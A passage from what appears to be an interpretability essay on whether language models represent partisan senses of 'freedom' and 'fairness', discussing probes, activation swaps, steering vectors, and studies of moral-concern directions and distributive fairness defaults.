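A gap between averages doesn't show whether the uses fall into two groups. Researchers could check by drawing a line from the average Democratic activation to the average Republican one, using half of the speakers, and seeing where the other speakers' uses lie along it. If each party contributes equally and its uses form a bell curve along this line with the same standard deviation, the combined curve has two humps only when the centres are more than two standard deviations apart.

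At D = 2, a classifier that guesses the party from a use's position along the line would be right 84% of the time. A probe can therefore do very well even when the uses form one continuous spread with no dividing point. At D = 4, the classifier would be right about 98% of the time and the curve would have two clear humps, as we would expect for "bank".

Researchers should also group the uses without looking at the party labels, because a word's uses can form two groups that don't divide by party. If 95% of the uses in one group are Democratic and 95% in the other are Republican, the groups could be partisan senses. If the proportions are 60–40 and 40–60, both parties use both senses, but in different proportions, as with "vet" on Twitter.

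Grouping a word's uses without labels is hard. Mosolova, Candito and Ramisch (2026), in *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved*, tested several methods on ordinary text and found that none beat putting all of a word's uses in one group. Language models asked to sort the uses mostly did worse. So if a method finds one group for "freedom", that is weak evidence of a single sense unless the same method finds two for a clearly ambiguous word like "bank". Researchers should make these measurements on the full activations, because a two-dimensional plot of several thousand dimensions can create or hide a division. Marques, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) built this and other precautions into a toolkit for comparing a word's uses across subjects.

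### New topics and swapped activations

If the parties have different senses of "freedom", the difference should hold across topics. Researchers could train a probe at "freedom" to tell Democratic from Republican uses in debates about guns, taxes and health care, then test it on debates about voting, abortion and schools. A probe that had learned only each party's arguments about guns would do badly. But a probe that had learned to recognise the speaker's party would do well even if both parties meant the same thing by "freedom", so the researchers would need to train a second probe at "government" and check whether the first transfers better.

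To test whether the model uses the difference, researchers could swap activations as Scott and colleagues did with ambiguous words. They would give the model a Democrat's passage about taxes, but replace the activation at "freedom" with the one from a Republican's passage on the same bill. They would then describe the cancelled bus and ask whether the passengers had lost any freedom. Asking about a new case later in the text avoids the problem with late-layer swaps, because the answer doesn't come directly from the replaced activation.

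*Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (2025) suggests a way to score the answers. To tell whether a model took an idiom literally, it adds up the probabilities of continuations that fit the literal reading and those that fit the figurative reading separately, then checks how both totals change after a swap. In the bus example, one total would cover answers that count the cancellation as a loss of freedom, and the other answers that don't.

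A simple swap would move the speaker's party across along with any partisan sense. In the earlier formula, h(w, s) = m(w) + s d + s i(w), the difference between a Republican and a Democratic "freedom" is 2d + 2i(freedom). If "government" has no partisan sense, its difference is just 2d. Researchers could average both differences over many matched passages and subtract:

2i(freedom) = difference at "freedom" − difference at "government"

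Adding only this remainder to the Democrat's "freedom" tests whether something specific to the word affects the verdict. Averaging over many ordinary words would estimate 2d more reliably than using "government" alone.

If the swap has no effect, the rest of the passage may still indicate how a Democrat would judge the bus. The researchers would need to show that the same procedure works on "bank", for example by changing whether the model predicts a continuation about mud or about a cashier. Even a clear effect would hold only for the conditions tested. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) notes that the results of swapping depend on the choice of prompts and on how researchers score the output.

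The four views predict different results:

| View | Gap at "freedom" | Groups | New topics | Adding the part specific to "freedom" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two partisan senses | Much larger than at "government" | Two, matching the parties | The probe at "freedom" transfers better than the one at "government" | Changes verdicts on new cases |
| Topic and attitude | Small once topics match | One | The probe transfers poorly, or only picks up approval | Changes the tone at most |
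| One meaning and a marker | About the same as at "government" | The same pattern at both words | Both probes transfer equally well | Has no effect, though adding the marker may |
| Shifting relations | Somewhat larger than at "government" | One continuous spread | The probe transfers best to related topics | Shifts verdicts by degrees |

The hardest possibilities to tell apart would be two partisan senses and shifting relations, because both predict that "freedom" stands out and that changing it affects the verdict. Moderate politicians could help decide between them. If there are two senses, each time a moderate uses "freedom", the use should fall into one group or the other, just as someone who talks equally often about rivers and money still means only one kind of "bank" each time. If the meaning shifts by degrees, most of the moderates' uses should lie in between.

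## What this means for reading and steering concepts such as fairness

Researchers who want to measure or steer the concept of fairness inside a model usually compute a single concept vector and label it "fairness". But Americans disagree about whether fairness means equal shares or reward for effort, so the vector could represent either conception, a blend of the two, or something both sides consider unfair, such as cheating.

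### What existing fairness vectors contain

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, computed vectors for the five groups of moral concerns in Haidt's theory. They started with published vignettes, which are one-sentence descriptions of someone doing something wrong, and had GPT-5 mini write more until there were about 200 for each concern. They also collected about 200 in which someone only breaks a social convention. For each of 14 open models, they then subtracted one average activation from another:

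v = average for unfair acts − average for breaches of convention

Both groups of vignettes describe bad behaviour, so this vector points towards the topic of fairness rather than towards fair treatment. A sentence about a crooked referee should score high on it.

Yu and colleagues tested the vectors on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. In the seven models not trained to follow instructions, posts about each concern scored slightly higher than non-moral posts at the best layer. The median AUC ranged from 0.56 for loyalty to 0.61 for authority, with fairness in between, so a post about fairness typically outscored a non-moral post only about 56% to 61% of the time. These figures somewhat overstate the separation, because Yu and colleagues picked the layer with the largest gap from those where moral posts scored higher. In three of the four Llama models, fairness posts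 scored lower than non-moral ones in some layers.

In 12 of the 14 models, posts about fairness were harder to tell apart from posts about authority than from posts about care. Haidt's theory would suggest the reverse, since it groups fairness with care. Yu and colleagues suspect that training rewards models for compliance, which would bring fairness and authority closer together. A simpler explanation is that cheating and fraud break rules, so they involve authority as well as fairness. Yu and colleagues had GPT-5.1 label SAE features using a definition of fairness that contrasted justice and rights with fraud, exploitation and cheating. People who favour equal shares and people who favour reward for effort both object to fraud. If the vignettes follow the same definition, the vector may represent what the two conceptions share and contain little about how they differ.

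Yu and colleagues also steered the models with the vectors while the models answered a questionnaire about moral values. Adding the fairness vector raised the fairness score in all 14 models, roughly in proportion to the steering strength, and subtracting it lowered the score. The questionnaire measures equality and proportionality separately, because recent versions of the theory treat them as two concerns, but Yu and colleagues averaged them into one score. If steering raised a model's agreement with equality by 0.6 points and lowered its agreement with proportionality by 0.2, the average would rise by 0.2, the same as if both had risen by 0.2. Reporting the two scores separately would show which happened.

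Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, compared the directions of six moral concerns, the usual five plus liberty, in three models from the OLMo family. Each direction came from a probe trained to tell 32 moral sentences from 32 neutral sentences on matching topics. In the smallest model, the six directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.01 for six non-moral concepts such as tense and sentiment. So the moral directions overlap a little, but the model doesn't represent them all as one general idea of wrongdoing. Fairness was again slightly closer to authority (0.29) than to care (0.26). Liberty, the concern most like "freedom" in this study, was also closest to authority (0.32). This may only be because sentences about oppression usually mention someone in power.

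A fairness vector may also depend heavily on the examples used to compute it. In the largest model, Reblitz-Richardson computed the fairness direction once from the original sentences and once from five of the published vignettes. The cosine similarity between the two directions was only 0.14. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions usually have a similarity within 0.03 of zero, so some of the overlap is real. But the two fairness directions are still 82 degrees apart, so pushing an activation along one moves it only 14% as far along the other. Noise from averaging only five vignettes must account for part of the gap.

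Neither study sorts its fairness examples into cases of equal shares and cases of proportional reward, so either could be mixing them.

### Averaging two conceptions

If a data set does mix the two conceptions, the vector is an average. Let u be a vector of length 1 for equal shares, let w be one for reward for effort, and let θ be the angle between them. If the data are balanced, the average is m = (u + w) / 2, and its cosine similarity with u is

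[(1 + cos θ) / 2] / √[(1 + cos θ) / 2] = √[(1 + cos θ) / 2] = cos(θ/2)

Its similarity with w is the same.

An average like this can easily pass as a valid fairness vector. Imagine testing it on divisions that are fair or unfair by the equal-shares standard. Say that the two groups lie two standard deviations apart along u, and that random variation is equally large in every direction. Measuring along u itself would give an AUC of 0.92. The average gives:

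| Angle between the conceptions | Cosine of the average with each | AUC of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| 90° | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| 120° | 0.50 | 0.76 |

When the two conceptions are 120 degrees apart, they partly oppose each other, and their average represents neither well. The average still has an AUC of 0.76, well above the figures for Reddit posts, so a researcher who saw that score might reasonably conclude that the vector works.

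The average also has no component along u − w, the direction that separates the two conceptions, because

(u + w) · (u − w) = |u|² − |w|² = 0

So reading along m can't show which conception a text relies on, and pushing along m can't move a model from one conception to the other. A researcher interested in partisan disagreement would most want to do these two things.

Real data sets are unlikely to be balanced. If the vector is 80% equal shares and 20% reward for effort, and the directions for those two senses are at right angles, its cosine is 0.97 with equal shares and 0.24 with reward for effort. If the directions are 120 degrees apart, the cosines are 0.97 and −0.28, so using the vector to make a model "fairer" would push it away from what many conservatives mean by fair.

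### The conception models apply by default

A model that has to judge fairness without being told whose fairness to use must still apply some standard. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, tested which one, using problems about dividing items between people. In one problem, the first person (call her Ann) values three items at 45, 20 and 35, and the second (Ben) values them at 35, 40 and 25. Economists have several standards for a good division:

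| Standard | Ann gets | Ben gets | Value to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equitability: both are equally satisfied | third item | first item | 35 and 35 |
| Envy-freeness: neither prefers the other's share | first item | second item | 45 and 40 |
| Maximin: the worse-off person does as well as possible | first item | second and third | 45 and 65 |
| Largest total value | first and third | second item | 80 and 40 |

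(The first two divisions leave one item unused.)

Hosseini and Khanna took most of their problems from an earlier experiment with people, who often chose divisions that satisfied everyone equally. In one problem, 33% of people picked the perfectly equal division. GPT-4o picked it once in 100 attempts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro never did. The models more often produced divisions that were free of envy or had a high total value.

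The results changed when the models could choose from a menu of four or five divisions. GPT-4o chose the equal division more than 60% of the time in every problem, and Claude did so more than 70% of the time in all but one. Gemini and Llama still hardly ever chose it.

The change seems to happen because an equal division is hard to find. In their explanations, the models often described handing out items one at a time to whoever valued them most, a shortcut that rarely produces an equal division. All four models date from 2024, and current models are much better at arithmetic, so this problem may have disappeared. The menu choices are better evidence of a default standard, and the four models disagreed on those.

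A persona prompt that names a conception of fairness doesn't guarantee that the model will apply it. When Hosseini and Khanna told GPT-4o that it cared about minimising inequality, it minimised inequality in only about 17% of its answers, and the other three models did this much less often.

These problems leave out the main American dispute about fairness, because Ann and Ben haven't worked for the items and so no division can reward effort. Asghari and Biały's *Triangles, Justice, and AI* comes closer by comparing Rawls with the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick. Rawls accepted inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off and everyone has a fair opportunity to get ahead. Nozick held that any distribution, however unequal, is just if people acquired what they have justly and exchanged it voluntarily.

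Asghari and Biały asked seven models how Rawls or Nozick would make an imaginary world just. Its inhabitants are thinking geometric shapes that don't choose their number of angles, and shapes with fewer angles find it easier to join the Highest Council. The researchers marked the answers as they would a student's essay. Five of the seven models applied Rawls correctly, and four applied Nozick correctly.

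Two of the mistakes are more informative than the totals because both credit Rawls's ideas to Nozick. One small model described Nozick's theory as "justice as fairness", which is Rawls's name for his own theory, and another credited Nozick with Rawls's maximin principle. If the errors were random, we'd expect some to credit Nozick's ideas to Rawls, but Asghari and Biały describe none. This is slight evidence that these models default to Rawls's ideas when they are uncertain.

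Asghari and Biały think Rawls's greater fame explains the models' trouble with Nozick. In the four models they could check, a famous passage by Rawls was more predictable than a famous one by Nozick, but among less famous passages, Nozick's were more predictable. The scenario may also have favoured Rawls, because unchosen advantages are central to his theory. Since the prompt named the philosopher, the experiment mostly shows whether a model can apply a conception, not which one it applies by default.

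A model's default might also depend on whose writing it predicts best. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026) ranked families of parties by how well ten models predicted their manifestos. On a scale from 0 to 4, where equal treatment would give every family 2, social democratic parties scored 3.0 to 3.3 and nationalist and radical right parties 0.4 to 0.8. Conservative parties (2.4 to 3.1) scored higher than socialist and other left parties (1.5 to 2.2), so predictability doesn't simply increase toward the left. The ranking provides little evidence about conceptions of fairness, because predictability also depends on vocabulary and style, but it is a reason to test a fairness vector separately on each party's writing.

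### Why a good detector can steer badly

Researchers who have settled on a conception can still compute its vector in more than one way. For each of six moral concerns, Reblitz-Richardson compared the direction a probe learned with the difference between the average moral and neutral activations. The two directions came from the same sentences, but their cosine similarity was only about 0.7.

The earlier two-number example of party mixed with topic shows how this can happen if we replace party with fairness. The difference between the averages points along (1, 0) and the best probe points along (1, −1), so the cosine between them is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71.

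The probe includes the second number only to cancel out the topic. If a researcher steers the model along (1, −1), this also changes the second number, which stays the same when a real text on a given topic goes from unfair to fair. Part of the steering therefore changes the topic.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether real models behave like this. They used three chat models and two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, and computed a whole series of directions between a probe and the difference of averages:

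w(λ) is proportional to (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δ

Here Δ is the difference between the two averages, Σ describes how activations vary within each group, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the direction w corrects for that variation, as a probe does. As λ grows very large, the correction disappears and w points along Δ.

A stronger push nearly always has a larger effect, so Sadeghi and Becker compared all the directions at the same level of side effect. They measured the side effect by how much each push changed the model's next-word predictions on unrelated sentences.

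The directions that detected a concept best were close to the probe, with AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of averages. The directions that steered best were closer to the difference of averages in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For truthfulness, the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of averages, but for sentiment it steered about as well. The loss in steering from using a probe therefore depends on the concept, and Sadeghi and Becker didn't test fairness or any other moral concept.

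Their results may explain the weak Reddit scores. Yu and colleagues used differences of averages, which work well for steering but often poorly for detection. A probe trained on the same activations might detect posts about fairness much more reliably. A researcher who wants both to read and to steer two conceptions of fairness may need four vectors, one for reading and one for steering each conception.

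### Steering that depends on context

By 2024, researchers had found that the same steering vector could work on some prompts and fail or backfire on others. A possible remedy is to use the context to decide when to steer, how strongly, or in which direction.

Sadeghi and Becker tried a simple version with 4,000 trivia questions, steering the models to answer "I don't know" instead of giving wrong answers. When they steered on every question, Llama 3.1 8B replaced 44% more of its uncertain wrong answers with "I don't know", but also 7% more of its correct ones. They then used a probe to flag questions that the model probably couldn't answer, and steered only on those. Llama's loss of correct answers fell to 2%, and it kept 65% of the improvement. Qwen kept 84% of the improvement, and its loss of correct answers fell from 3% to 0.8%. Gemma lost few correct answers even when steered on every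 question.

Sadeghi and Becker also compared the two methods after weakening ordinary steering until it lost as many correct answers as selective steering. Selective steering removed more uncertain errors in all three models, but the advantage was large only in Qwen (25% versus 12%).

For fairness, context would have to determine which conception to push towards as well as whether to push. With u for equal shares and w for reward for effort, we could write

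h′ = h + α [p u + (1 − p) w]

where p runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the passage. It might be close to 1 when a user asks how to divide a cake among children and close to 0 when the question is about a sales bonus. This agrees with Gallie's observation that both conceptions appear in any morality worth the name. If p is always 0.5, the formula gives the average again.

Somebody has to decide what p depends on. If it depends on the situation, everyone who asks about the same bonus gets the same advice, but a Democrat and a Republican in the same office could get opposite advice if it depends on the user's politics. Interpretability research can make either system possible, but choosing between them is a moral and political decision.

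A weighted sum may also be too simple when the two conceptions conflict. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on dilemmas that set one moral concern against another, such as a nurse who breaks protocol to ease a dying patient's pain. In the smallest model, the directions for the two concerns together accounted for only about 12% of the dilemma's direction, compared with 4% for pairs of concerns that weren't involved. Some of the remainder probably reflects the dilemmas' narrative style. But if a model also represents the conflict itself separately, changing p won't fully control how it handles a dispute between equality and effort.

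### Building and testing a vector

How researchers should compute a vector for "fair" depends on which of the four views about partisan meaning is right. If Democrats and Republicans have separate senses of the word, researchers should compute separate vectors from the cases each party judges fair or unfair. If the parties differ only in topic and attitude, one vector is enough, but its fair and unfair examples have to cover the same topics and use the same tone.

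One vector is also enough if models encode one meaning of fairness and represent the speaker's party separately. In that case, the examples used to build the vector should include as many fair as unfair ones from each party. If Democrats wrote most of the fair ones, the vector would also represent a Democratic speaker, and steering with it could make the model more partisan or even lead it to invent quotations from politicians, as in Tam's experiments.

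If a political viewpoint rearranges the model's concepts, a vector computed without a persona may give different readings once the model adopts one, as the morality probes did in the persona experiment. Researchers would then need to recompute the vector for each viewpoint and check how far it had moved.

A researcher who doesn't know which view is right can still proceed:

1. State the conception in words, for example "equal shares regardless of effort", and use that as the vector's label.
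2. Ask Democrats and Republicans to judge the same cases, and compute a vector from each side's judgments.
3. Compare the two vectors with each other, and compare vectors from two halves of the same side.
4. Test each vector on the other side's judgments and on texts by speakers who weren't in the training data.
5. Steer with the vector and report everything that changes.

The third step needs the comparison within each side because noise alone will separate two vectors. Suppose two vectors, each computed from a different sample of 100 Democratic judgments, have a similarity of 0.80, and two Republican vectors computed the same way do too. If a Democratic and a Republican vector have a similarity of 0.75, dividing 0.75 by 0.80 estimates the similarity without noise at about 0.94, or an angle of about 20 degrees. The average of the two noise-free party vectors would then have a cosine of 0.98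 with each. If the similarity between parties were only 0.20, the estimate without noise would be 0.25, or about 76 degrees, and the average would have a cosine of 0.79 with each.

The fifth step should score equality and proportionality separately, and also measure the partisan slant of the output and the model's general ability. Yu and colleagues checked general ability with a broad multiple-choice exam. At the steering strengths used in their main experiments, scores fell by at most 2.25 percentage points in any of the 11 models they tested. They didn't measure in any detail whether steering changed how often the models refused requests or produced biased or toxic text. They did test whether a vector running from authority to care changed how the models described their own politics. It moved the answer in the expected liberal direction in only 4 of the 14 models, though the test was a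 single question and therefore noisy.

A push in a random direction is another useful control, because any large enough disturbance changes some answers. In the trivia experiment, a random push with the same side effect made Llama give up 7% more of its uncertain errors, compared with 44% for the real vector. Reblitz-Richardson's steering tests had no such control, so the paper treats them as preliminary.

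### When a single vector is enough

All this may be unnecessary for many purposes. A program that finds complaints about unfair treatment only needs to recognise the subject, and both sides would recognise a complaint about a crooked referee. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on short, plain sentences, but for every moral concern, the moral text scored higher along the probe's direction than its neutral counterpart in more than 95% of the longer dilemmas. The probes in the persona experiment also stayed accurate on uncontroversial statements under nearly every condition.

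Splitting the data also makes each vector noisier, because it is based on fewer examples. In the example with an angle of 20 degrees, a vector from 100 Democratic judgments would have an expected cosine of about 0.89 with the true Democratic vector. Adding 100 Republican judgments would raise that to about 0.93, so the pooled vector would represent the Democrats' conception better than one from their own judgments alone. At 90 degrees, the pooled vector's expected cosine would be only 0.63. With this much noise, pooling helps when the angle is less than about 35 degrees.

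Nobody has published the angle for fairness, and it probably depends on which cases researchers choose. It could be close to zero for cheating at cards or taking bribes, and much larger for pay, inheritance and taxation. People who want to steer a model by fairness are likely to care most about the second group.
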